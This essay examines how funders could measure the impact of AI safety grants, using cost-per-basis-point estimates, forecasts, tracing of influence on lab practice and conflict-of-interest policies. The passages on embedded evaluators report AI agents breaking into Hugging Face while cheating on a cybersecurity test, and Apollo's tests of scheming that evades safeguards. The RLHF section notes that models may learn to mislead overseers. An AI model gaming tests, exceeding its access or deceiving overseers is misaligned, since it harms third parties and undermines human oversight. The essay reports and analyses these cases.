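To decide whether a grant is worth its price, a fund can divide the cost by the reduction in risk:

Cost per basis point = cost of the grant / reduction in risk in basis points

The method then requires the maximum price that funders should be willing to pay for each basis point. Sempere used Zhang's estimate of $100 million to $1 billion and concluded that GovAI's work was worth $7.2 billion to $72 billion. But he calculated this with 72 basis points instead of the 52 he had just reported. At 5.2 basis points, the work would be worth $520 million to $5.2 billion.

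That is the value of GovAI as a whole, and crediting all of it to one grant would be wrong. If the $429,770 grant produced a tenth of that value, it reduced risk by 0.52 basis points at about $830,000 per basis point, far below Zhang's maximum. Even at the bottom of his range, the grant would have been worth making if it reduced risk by 0.0043 basis points. Few people could confidently say whether a grant had that large an effect, so nearly any project with a plausible story can pass this test.

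The detector grant's theory of impact ended with a 0.5% chance that a company would hold back a deceptive model. To calculate the cost per basis point, the fund also needs to estimate the chance that releasing such a model would lead to an existential catastrophe.

| Chance that such a release leads to catastrophe | Reduction in risk | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 basis points | $3 million |
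| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 basis points | $30 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0005 basis points | $300 million |

The grant is a bargain in the first two rows, but in the last it is worth making only if the fund accepts a price in the upper part of Zhang's range. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between the rows. Even if the fund predicted everything about the detector correctly, it could still misjudge the detector's value by a factor of 100.

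### Newer attempts

Recent work has mostly avoided estimating existential risk and chosen an outcome that someone can observe. Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, chose videos because they were easier to measure than technical research. The unit was a minute of viewing, adjusted for quality. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a response to the post, gives the formula:

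Quality-adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × quality of audience × fidelity of message × alignment of message

View counts and video lengths are public, and a channel's owner can look up the share watched, but the last three factors are judgements. If each is off by a factor of two, the total could be off by a factor of eight. An equivalent unit for technical research, such as a quality-adjusted paper, would rely even more on judgement.

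In 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, applied its forecaster to 18 public funding proposals. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by one of its employees, explains that the forecaster estimated the probability that a named outsider would take a costly, publicly documented action based on the project's new work by the end of 2028. It estimated this probability if a donor gave nothing, part of the amount requested or all of it. The estimated effect of the donation is the difference between the probabilities for giving the full amount and giving nothing. The probability for giving nothing allows for other donors stepping in, so the estimate partly accounts for what would have happened without the donation.

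The last column below divides the cost by that difference for six of the research and training projects.

| Project | Full request | Chance with nothing | Chance with full request | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | $5,000 |
| Abram Demski's theoretical research | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | $13,000 |
| Thane Ruthenis's theoretical research | $200,000 | 21% | 34% | $15,000 |
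| Apart Research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% | $37,000 |
| Transluce | $1,960,000 | 21% | 31% | $196,000 |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | $196,000 |

These probabilities are not a ranking, because the outcomes aren't equally valuable. Transluce has to get two leading AI companies or government institutes to document its tools in official evaluations, while Apart only needs two outside groups to build on or cite its research. According to FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts*, many such organisations already use Transluce's tools privately but rarely name the toolmaker in public. Transluce's low probability may therefore reflect how companies write their reports more than how useful its tools are.

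The result for Timaeus is more encouraging. The forecaster found that the group had merged with Resolution after the 2024 request, so another donation would make little difference. A donor who read only the old proposal could easily have missed the merger.

Nobody can check the forecasts' accuracy until the end of 2028, and even then only in part, because the donor will never see how each project would have done with a different amount of money. If a project succeeds after full funding, that doesn't show that the money raised its chances by ten points. FutureSearch's forecaster also never contacted the applicants, and the post warns that it may underweight warning signs that barely affect the chosen outcome.

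### The argument over explicit numbers

In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (September 2025) asked for public estimates of how much a $10 million donation to a given organisation would reduce the risk of extinction from AI. He gave 0.01% to 0.1% as an example answer, which would be $1 million to $10 million per basis point. No one could point him to a list of such estimates, only to a few attempts, mainly Sempere's.

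Michael Dickens replied that making such an estimate would require inventing some of the inputs, that readers would disagree widely about them, and that changing them would radically change the result. He still thought people should make more of these estimates. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, pointed out that the estimates would go out of date quickly. A research area can go in and out of fashion within a few years, while one study GiveWell relies on took eight years to publish. She also thought that fewer small and medium-sized donors would use the results.

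Some large funders do use numerical estimates. An adviser at Longview Philanthropy said in the same discussion that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates, though its method differs from GiveWell's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* says that the fund's recommendations came from the numerical estimates in the S-process. Those estimates only need to compare projects with one another, so recommenders don't have to estimate how much a project reduces existential risk.

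The GovAI example supports both sides of the argument. In Sempere's post, one result is half what it should be, another is ten times too high, and a third uses the wrong figure from the line above. None looks obviously wrong, because people have no intuition for whether an organisation reduces existential risk by five basis points or 50. "8.1 basis points" sounds like a measurement, and a donor could easily give it more weight than a grantmaker's remark that GovAI seems very promising.

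But an outsider can find all three mistakes only because Sempere published his numbers. His table of inputs also shows what to investigate next. DeepMind's share hardly affects the answer, while the range for GovAI's effect changes it by a factor of 100, so a fund should spend its time asking people at DeepMind what GovAI changed. Two grantmakers who both call GovAI promising might also discover, once they write down numbers, that one has in mind a five-point improvement and the other a tenth of a point.

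Austin, from Manifund, suggested two reasons why such estimates are rarely published. Grantmakers who are able to produce them belong to a small field, where publishing criticism takes a thick skin. Open Philanthropy and Longview can also show their analyses to their own donors without publishing them. In April 2026, he said Manifund had no analyses planned after the one on videos.

Neel Nanda thought that any estimate that ignored the field's fundamental disagreements was "pretty doomed", but that it might be productive to say what a grant would achieve under stated assumptions. For GovAI, a fund could publish one estimate assuming a 1% chance of AGI before 2030 (1.4 basis points) and another assuming a 30% chance (40.5 basis points). Donors could then use the one closest to their own view, although both would still depend on the same guess about what GovAI changed at DeepMind.

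## Tracing funded research into laboratory practice and public policy

FutureSearch began with a project and estimated the chance that someone outside it would act on its work. A fund can also start with something an AI company or government already does and look for the research behind it. This may reveal influence that the grantees didn't know about, and it makes the fund consider sources other than its own grants.

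### Tracing a practice back to its sources

Suppose it is early 2029 and the hypothetical detector seems to have succeeded. An AI company has stated in a safety report that it uses this kind of tool to check each new model for false answers. The fund wants to know whether its $150,000 contributed to this.

1. Describe the practice precisely enough to ask about it. "The company uses interpretability" gives the fund nobody to talk to. "Since October 2028, the release team has run a detector on every new model" gives it a date and a team.
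2. List the possible sources before looking for evidence about any of them. They might include the funded detector, the company's own research, a rival university's paper, a demand from a large customer and a recent accident.
3. Find dated evidence linking each source to the decision. If the company's engineers began their detector in March 2027 and the grantees released theirs in December, the grant can't have started the company's project, though it may have improved it.
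4. Ask what the company would have done without the funded work. It might have used the rival paper's method, waited another year or never checked at all.
5. Trace the research back to everyone who paid for it. If the grantees also had a second grant, the two funders share the credit.

Small details can help with the third step. Two teams may independently decide to look for false answers, but they are unlikely to pick the same unusual threshold or make the same coding mistake.

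### How strong is the evidence?

The table lists the evidence from weakest to strongest. A *system card* is a company's report on how it tested a new model, and a *safety framework* is its plan for what to do if its models become dangerous.

| Evidence | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A citation | Someone there knew about the work | People cite work they haven't used |
| A mention in a system card or safety framework | The company connects the work with a particular test or rule | Someone may have added the reference after the decision |
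| The company hires the authors | It values their skills, and they may bring the method with them | They may work on something else |
| Joint work | The company's staff have used the method at least once | They may drop it afterwards |
| Testimony by the person who decided | Why they chose it and what they would otherwise have done | They may misremember, or want to please the grantee |

Evidence of influence is strong if it would be much more likely with the funded work's influence than without it. Suppose the fund starts with a 25% chance that its detector led to the company's. The company would cite the grantees' paper 90% of the time if it had built on their work, but also 60% of the time if it hadn't, because authors routinely cite related papers. A citation would therefore raise the chance only to 33%. An engineer's email from the week of the decision, comparing the funded detector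 with the alternatives and choosing it, might turn up 30% of the time if the company had built on the grantees' work and 3% of the time if it hadn't, so finding one would raise the chance from 25% to 77%.

The ranking is only a default. A system card that explains exactly how the company adapted the funded detector is better evidence than a vague letter of thanks from an executive.

### The Research Excellence Framework

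The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), which assesses universities' research about every seven years, has included tracing of this kind since 2014. In the next exercise, REF 2029, research outputs will count for 55% of the result, impact for 25%, and strategy, people and research environment for 20% (University of Warwick, *Impact Assessment in the Research Excellence Framework*). The results inform how the four UK higher education funding bodies divide about £2 billion a year (Corradi, Emmett and Piotrowski, 2026, *REF 2029 Town Hall*). If the money followed those weights exactly, about £500 million a year would depend on impact.

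Universities present evidence of their research's impact in *impact case studies*. Interim guidance from REF 2029 (2025) allows them up to 2,200 words per case study to describe the research, explain how it led to the impact, and identify who benefited and when. Each case study can list up to six research outputs and up to ten outside sources that could confirm its claims, including no more than five individuals.

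The REF's definition of impact covers any effect outside academia, including a change in someone's practice and the prevention of harm. If a company adopted the detector, that would therefore count as impact even if the detector never detected anything. A paper that changed only how other academics work would not count as impact, although it could earn credit in other parts of the exercise.

A university must also show that its research made a "distinct and material contribution", meaning that without the research the impact would not have happened or would have been significantly smaller. This is the counterfactual question in the fourth step above, but the panel has to decide for itself whether bringing a practice forward by six months is enough. If the panel finds no such contribution, it grades the case study as unclassified.

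Panels judge the impact's *reach* and *significance*. Imperial College London's *Engagement and Impact* describes reach as the extent and diversity of those who benefit, and significance as how much they benefit. The impact must have occurred between August 2020 and July 2028, but the research can date back to 2008. This leaves much more time for effects to appear than the Alignment Project's final reports do, because grantees write those reports when their funding ends.

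Alignment funders could borrow two other features. If an outside funder paid for the research, the university must record the grant number and amount, so that funders can trace the results of their grants. Universities can also submit confidential case studies with the permission of the organisation concerned, so an AI company could confirm privately that it uses a test.

The system is much less useful for learning how often research succeeds. A department with 100 full-time staff submits six case studies, and REF 2029 tells universities to choose their strongest, not a representative sample. Several universities can also claim the same impact if each made a distinct contribution, so adding up their claims would count some impacts more than once. Panels judge the text without following its links, and the organisers audit the outside sources for only some case studies, so a well-written exaggeration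 could go unnoticed.

Some critics worry that the REF favours impacts that are easy to document. NCCPE's *Research Excellence Framework*, from a body that supports public engagement by universities, reports concerns that such engagement is harder to demonstrate than economic impact and less likely to be rated highly. About half of the case studies in earlier exercises still featured public engagement. The impact of videos about AI safety would be similarly hard to demonstrate.

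Others objected to the old rule that the research behind a case study had to reach a minimum quality, saying it was burdensome and excluded valuable local research. The organisers have since dropped it. Dropping such a rule for alignment research would be risky, because a company that adopts a faulty test may release a model it should have held back.

Corradi and colleagues, who work on the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), acknowledge that linking it to funding "inevitably drives behaviour". An alignment fund that based renewals on impact case studies like the REF's could expect grantees to spend time collecting letters from engineers at AI companies, who have little to lose by being generous about the research's influence.

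### Anthropic and its outside evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy on the MIRI papers and now runs Anthropic, promised to let *embedded evaluators* work inside the company. These are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models and training methods. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

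A donor to METR might want to claim some credit for this. The table lists the main possible sources of the practice.

| Possible source | Date | Evidence for a link |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | The year before October 2026 | Joint work, and Amodei named METR as an example |
| Research on auditing AI companies | January 2026 | It came before the pledge |
| Faster AI progress | Summer 2026 onwards | Amodei gave it as a reason |
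| The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | July 2026 | Amodei gave it as a reason |
| Bank supervision | Long established | Amodei and Anthropic both used the comparison |

The strongest evidence about the timing is Amodei's own account. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that two things had convinced him of the need to slow down. One was the speed of recent progress. The other was an incident in which OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He also admitted to similar but less serious incidents at Anthropic, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Neither reason was a research paper, though a chief executive explaining his decisions to the public may leave some reasons out.

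METR could still have contributed indirectly. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident together and published their findings in August. Amodei could say whether he relied on those findings or would have reached the same view from OpenAI's account.

The case for the auditing research's influence is weaker. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) published *Frontier AI Auditing*, on third-party assessment of AI companies' safety and security, eight months before the pledge. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says it has been building its system of outside evaluators since 2025. If so, the paper can't have prompted the system, though earlier drafts or conversations could have influenced it, and the paper could have shaped its later design.

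METR's earlier work probably influenced Anthropic's choice of evaluator more than its decision to have one. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it got the wider access, so both sides knew what working together involved. By mid-October, it was the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, was at the lowest level and still needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

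Without METR, Anthropic would still have had Accenture, a consultancy it had already named as an embedded evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR's main contribution may therefore be that the most privileged evaluator is more independent than it would otherwise have been.

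Anthropic was discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funding. If METR works on those terms, its donors are paying for the six people at Anthropic and can fairly claim the evaluation as an output. They would need much better evidence to claim that they caused Anthropic to let outside evaluators in.

METR may also have influenced the terms. It can publish without Anthropic's approval, and it can publicly challenge the narrowly defined redactions that Anthropic is allowed to require. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. This could be because METR bargained successfully or because Anthropic worried about how the earlier report had made it look. METR published its own proposals for such arrangements the day before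 the announcement, too late for the proposals themselves to have caused the change.

### OpenAI and Apollo

On the day Amodei made Anthropic's pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will spend four months testing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect it.

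The link to Apollo's earlier research is fairly strong. Apollo tested for this kind of scheming with OpenAI in September 2025, and OpenAI then chose Apollo to investigate the same problem with more access. Apollo's early funders included Open Philanthropy, the SFF and Manifund's regrantors. Its founder has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS, so MATS's funders can claim some credit too.

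OpenAI's decision to invite outsiders, like Anthropic's, has other explanations. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which large AI companies had signed in late September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also describes political pressure on the company, including a lawsuit by the state of California over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. If Apollo hadn't existed, OpenAI would probably have signed agreements with the other three firms, and perhaps asked one of them to look for scheming. The value of Apollo's early grants depends on how much worse that firm's investigation would have been than Apollo's.

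Funders also need to check whether companies have done what they promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators get selected resources rather than the access an employee has. Amodei had promised permanent access, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, while Apollo's assessment is a four-month pilot. A funder who recorded only that both companies had adopted embedded evaluators would miss these differences.

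FutureSearch's forecast depends on two companies or institutes documenting Transluce's tools. Transluce has now agreed, at OpenAI's request, to look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which provides an early check on the forecast. If OpenAI documents Transluce's tools in the results, it will count as one of the two.

### The White House Accord

The accord is a harder case for a funder because several decisions separate it from any grant. Its signatories committed to independent external auditors, although the agreement is voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the accord had advocated steps similar to his own across the industry, and he proposed putting embedded evaluators into law.

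OpenAI says directly that the accord affected what it did, though companies have a reason to present themselves as keeping their promises. The evidence that research influenced the accord is much weaker. Brundage and colleagues published their paper on auditing, a similar subject, before the accord, but Amodei's essay and the Hugging Face attack also came before it and were related to its subject. Even if the accord cited the paper in a footnote, that would only show that someone involved knew about the paper. To find out whether it had any influence, a funder would have to ask the officials who drafted the accord where the idea of external auditors came from and whether they had considered leaving it out.

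A funder can also claim less credit for an outcome when the chain of events leading to it is long. Suppose a METR donor estimates a 30% chance that Anthropic wouldn't have made its pledge without METR's earlier reviews, a 40% chance that the accord wouldn't have included auditors without the pledge, and a 50% chance that OpenAI wouldn't have signed its agreements without that part of the accord. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance that METR's reviews led to OpenAI's agreements by this route. Altman's promise to match Anthropic provides another route, so the total could be higher, but the donor shouldn't simply add the two probabilities, because the routes aren't separate.

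### When the source is inside the company

AI companies do much of the research that affects their own practices, so tracing influence only through published papers will favour outside grantees. A company's engineers may have had the same idea before a grantee did and never published it.

Evidence from inside companies also shapes public policy. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that the risks of AI had become undeniable. His main example was Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which had shown that frontier models could threaten cybersecurity. If a government tightened its rules after a fund paid for research on AI and hacking, officials might have read the funded papers, but they might also have been reacting to what Anthropic said about its model.

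Hiring makes internal and outside research harder to separate. If a company hires the two detector researchers in 2028 and they build its detector, the tool is the company's work, but they may have learned how to make it during the grant. The fund should ask what knowledge they brought with them and how much of it they would have had without the grant. It should also count as a loss any outside research they would have done if the company hadn't hired them.

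### When nobody reports that a test went unused

Grantees usually tell their funders when a company adopts their work. They may never learn that an engineer tried it for an afternoon and gave up, or that others never read the paper.

A fund can ask potential users directly about everything it paid for. Suppose it has funded 20 tests, and grantees report that companies use four of them. The fund sends the full list to safety engineers at five companies and asks whether they use each test, have tried and dropped it, or have never tried it. The engineers confirm that they use three of the four, along with two others that the grantees didn't know were in use. They have tried and dropped six of the remaining tests and never tried the other nine.

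The fund's success rate is now five in 20 instead of four, but the fund may learn more from the six abandoned tests. If engineers dropped four of them because the tests took too long to run, the fund should ask its next applicants about running time. To detect engineers who tick boxes out of politeness, it can add an invented test to the list and count how many say they use it.

Some companies will refuse to answer, and they may do so whether or not they use the research. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI suggests a partial solution. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. A fund could similarly ask companies to confirm or deny that they use a test, and report how many declined.

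### Adoption can do little good, or harm

Even having METR's team inside Anthropic doesn't show that Anthropic's models have become safer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell welcomed the step but argued that six people can't audit a leading AI company. They will have to read a huge number of internal documents while designing their own tests, so they will miss things. If the public assumes METR has checked everything, the arrangement could create false confidence. A funder should therefore look for decisions that changed because of what the evaluators found, such as a company delaying a release or fixing a training method.

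Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, is a harder example. Companies adopted it widely, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Some people in the field consider it one of alignment's most useful contributions, while others think it sped up the development of dangerous AI.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defends his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He wanted to train AI systems by having people judge their actions, but most researchers he talked to thought collecting so many judgements was impractical. Showing that the method could work would let researchers move on to harder problems, such as systems that mislead the people judging them. More ambitious proposals use the same technical components, and he thought researchers would learn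 more from building a basic solution than from arguing about its likely flaws.

Oliver Habryka of the LTFF replied that RLHF had also made chatbots commercially viable. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed about what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT became popular mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. Habryka doubted this. He took the bad behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't a viable product, but he was relying on someone else's guess about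 how Microsoft had trained it.

OpenAI had also released two similar models, one trained with RLHF and one without. Christiano had seen comparisons showing a real but modest difference between them. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI might have trained the two models on different data, so even this comparison couldn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

The dispute narrowed once Habryka and Christiano discussed numbers. Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept that, and thought such an increase might bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. Habryka thought the money would speed up progress three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. If the effect grows in proportion, AGI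 would arrive three to ten weeks sooner. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

Another objection is that RLHF hides problems by teaching models to behave in ways that look good. Christiano replied that without RLHF, companies would have hidden these problems with cruder methods, and that RLHF makes it easier to create realistic examples of models misleading their overseers for researchers to study.

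One commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it had done harm. Christiano answered that doing something earlier still matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. But a funder can't excuse the harm by saying that someone else would have done the work and then claim the whole benefit. If a grant brings a method forward by a year, the funder should count both the safety research and the commercial use that the extra year allows.

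This makes commercially useful alignment research especially hard to evaluate. Companies are most likely to adopt methods that improve their products, but they also have the most reason to develop those methods themselves, and adopting them sooner is more likely to speed up AI development. If the detector also made a chatbot more accurate, companies might adopt it within weeks. The fund would then have clear evidence of use, but less reason to think its grant was necessary or that the overall effect was good.

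## Self-reports, missing information and conflicts of interest

Paul Christiano knew more about his work on RLHF than any outsider could, but he also had a reason to defend it. Nearly everyone funders ask has a similar conflict of interest. Grantees usually want another grant, and grantmakers want their past decisions to look good. Many of the field's experts have also worked with, lived with or invested in the people they assess.

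### What the grantee knows and the funder doesn't

The two researchers who want to build the detector of false answers know things that aren't in their application. An early version may have failed on two of three models, or one of the researchers may be about to take a job elsewhere. Economists call this gap between what applicants and funders know *information asymmetry*. Applicants with a weak plan have as much reason to sound confident as those with a strong one, so confidence is poor evidence that a plan is good.

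Researchers know more about their work than the fund does, and after a year the gap is wider. For example, the fund may see a paper on a detector that catches 80% of false answers, but only the researchers know whether that was their first version or the best of 20, and whether they spent twelve months on it or three.

Grantees who want a renewal need their reports to make a good impression. They can do this without lying, for example by writing that a detector works and leaving out that it works only on small models. A fund that expects such omissions may discount every report it reads, which is unfair to candid grantees and gives them a reason to exaggerate next time.

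The evaluation specialist who audited 17 training programmes noticed that the most impressive figures tended to come with the least supporting detail. LASR Labs' claim that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security appeared only in recruitment posts, and the Talos Fellowship's 70% figure appeared only in an appeal for donations. MATS and ARENA, which publish proper reports, gave more modest numbers and explained the limitations of those numbers. LASR Labs may be more successful, but outsiders can't check whether it is.

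### How much an exaggerator must stand to lose

Suppose an honest report gives a researcher a 50% chance of a $50,000 renewal, and an exaggerated one gives a 70% chance. The exaggeration is worth 20% of $50,000, or $10,000. If the fund audits one report in ten and always catches exaggeration, the researcher has a one-in-ten chance of paying the penalty. Exaggerating stops being worthwhile only if that penalty is more than $100,000. In general:

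Smallest sufficient loss = gain from exaggerating / (share of reports audited × chance that an audit catches it)

| Share of reports audited | Audits always catch it | Audits catch it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| One in four | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| All | $10,000 | $20,000 |

If the fund cancels a $50,000 renewal that a researcher had a 70% chance of getting, the researcher loses an expected $35,000. Other penalties, such as repaying the first grant or losing later ones, have to make up the remaining $65,000 of the required $100,000 penalty. If cancellation is the only penalty, the fund has to audit at least 29% of reports.

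In a field with so few funders, a reputation for dishonesty could easily cost someone more than $100,000. But a fund may hesitate to ruin a career over a mild exaggeration, and the threat won't deter grantees who expect this. Audits also work only on claims that someone can check. An auditor can run the detector on a large model, but can't easily verify a claim of growing interest from AI companies. Grantees who fear an audit may therefore exaggerate in vaguer terms.

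It may be easier to reduce what researchers gain by exaggerating. If an expert reads the work before each renewal, an exaggerated report might raise the researcher's chances by only five percentage points, which is worth $2,500. With one report in ten audited, a loss of $25,000 for those caught would be enough to offset that gain. A fund can also renew some grants whose holders clearly reported a failure, to show other grantees that candour doesn't end funding.

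### A short form with random audits

In an online discussion about the lack of published reviews at EA Funds, one participant suggested a cheap system. The fund would automatically email grantees a form showing what they had written in their applications and asking how well they had met their objectives. A person would then audit a random sample of the answers.

Another participant thought self-assessments might be better than nothing but doubted that the incentives would ever be good enough to make them trustworthy. This person preferred outside checks, even very quick ones that skipped small grants and only noted whether there was any evidence that a project had happened.

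Even if the audits deterred nobody, they would help the fund estimate how much grantees exaggerate. Suppose 200 grantees return the form and 150 of them claim success. The fund audits 20 forms at random. Fifteen of these claim success, and 12 of the claims hold up. The other five admit failure, and the auditor agrees. The fund would then estimate that 80% of the 150 claims are true, for a success rate of 60% instead of 75%. With only 15 claims checked, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 70%. At one day per audit, the 20 audits would take one person a month of working time.

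The fund should draw its audit sample from all its grants, including those whose holders never returned the form. Otherwise a grantee with something to hide can avoid the audit by not answering. Holding back a small final payment until the form arrives would also help.

### Grantmakers who know the applicant

When Evan Hubinger helped fund Timaeus, he was backing Jesse Hoogland, whom he had mentored. A mentor may like a former student, agree with them about which research matters, and gain some credit if the student succeeds. Ryan Kidd, another regrantor on that grant, helps run MATS, which now cites Timaeus as an example of its influence.

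Richardson treats Hubinger's connection as an advantage and calls this kind of case the "sweet spot" for regranting. Donors can easily learn that Hubinger is a good researcher, but not what he knows about the people he has worked with, and barring him from the decision would have wasted that knowledge.

This is a good argument for letting a mentor help choose a grant, but a much weaker one for letting the mentor judge the results, because by then outsiders can read the papers. Richardson's review had a similar conflict of interest, since he worked for Manifund and invited readers to help fund its next round of regranting.

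In *Request for Feedback*, a draft policy from 2020, the LTFF asked for comments on how to handle personal ties between fund managers and applicants. Managers would have to step aside from decisions about close relatives and current romantic partners. They could still vote on applications from housemates and close friends, as long as the fund made the connection public. The draft described close friends as people who spent about four hours a month together.

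Some readers found this too lax. They wanted managers to step aside for close friends and collaborators as well, and pointed out that a recused manager could still give colleagues information. The draft's author replied that usually only one or two managers knew enough to judge a project, and that the whole fund could discuss each grant for no more than about an hour. If the manager who knew most stepped aside, the others would have to take that person's word, so their votes would only appear independent. The author added that stricter recusal would put researchers at a disadvantage for getting to know grantmakers.

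These are real drawbacks for a part-time team. But one critic noted that recusal achieves nothing if the conflicted manager effectively decides anyway. The author compromised by seeking more outside references for such grants and giving the conflicted manager's vote less weight.

A working policy that EA Funds shared with forum readers relied more on recusal and less on disclosure. Managers with a conflict would normally leave the discussion and the vote, but could still answer questions. The fund didn't have to publish the conflict. It might still make a grant, after careful discussion, if the only person who understood a technical proposal was the applicant's housemate and no other good grantmaker was available.

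Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, everyone who investigates grants keeps a list of relevant financial interests and relationships, including family, close friends, former employers, mentors and mentees. They update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the investigator from the case. Usually only one other person has to approve a grant, so the first option may involve telling just one colleague.

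### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed several personal ties when it announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were OpenAI researchers, technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and housemates of its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with a leading AI developer. It consulted other safety organisations and AI laboratories, but relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates. It thought the existing friendships would help it communicate with the grantee, so the ties that could have biased its decision were also a small part of the case for the grant.

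Karnofsky's new seat on OpenAI's board also created a conflict of interest for the later evaluation. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years. It would first ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, so its staff would have to judge how useful their own boss had been. Coefficient Giving now generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and suggests that they attend board meetings as observers or give detailed feedback instead.

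Readers know about these ties because Open Philanthropy published them in March 2017. That August it generally stopped publishing such disclosures and removed most of the old ones from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some disclosures had unnecessarily invaded the privacy of staff and grantees. Staff still had to tell the people approving a grant about such relationships. Open Philanthropy did not want to rule out applicants its staff knew, because it would then miss some of its best opportunities.

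One commenter on the LTFF's draft said that Open Philanthropy's silence made them trust its work significantly less, since any given decision might be biased. They saw less need for public disclosure at Open Philanthropy than at the LTFF, because Open Philanthropy mainly advised a few very rich people who could ask for details in private, while the LTFF's donors had only what the fund published. But researchers trying to learn from Open Philanthropy's grants also have only what it publishes, so they can't tell which grants involved personal ties and compare them with the rest.

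### AI companies and their shareholders

The AI companies that back the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute says include Amazon Web Services, may score applications by their own criteria. A company could use its scores to favour research that would improve its products, or to mark down a project that might embarrass it. It could also use them to indicate which methods its engineers would adopt, something few outside reviewers know.

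The AI Security Institute could check how much the companies influenced the awards by ranking the applications again without their scores and counting how many of the 60 awards would change. If only one or two did, critics would have little reason to worry about the scoring, though companies might still influence which topics the programme covers.

Experts in the field also hold overlapping roles. Zico Kolter advises the Alignment Project. Observer's *Eric Schmidt’s $10 Million Bet on A.I. Safety* (2025) describes him as a member of OpenAI's board and a recipient of a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, which also backs the Alignment Project. Eric Schmidt, who founded Schmidt Sciences with his wife, has invested in AI companies including Mistral AI and Inflection AI. Because of these ties, funders and advisers who endorse the same research may be less independent of one another than they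 look, though the ties are not evidence of bad decisions.

Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, have, or had, the largest financial stake. They were early investors in Anthropic, and Moskovitz was a non-voting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that the couple moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling them. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

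Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a Forbes estimate that puts the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, 0.8% would be worth $12 billion.

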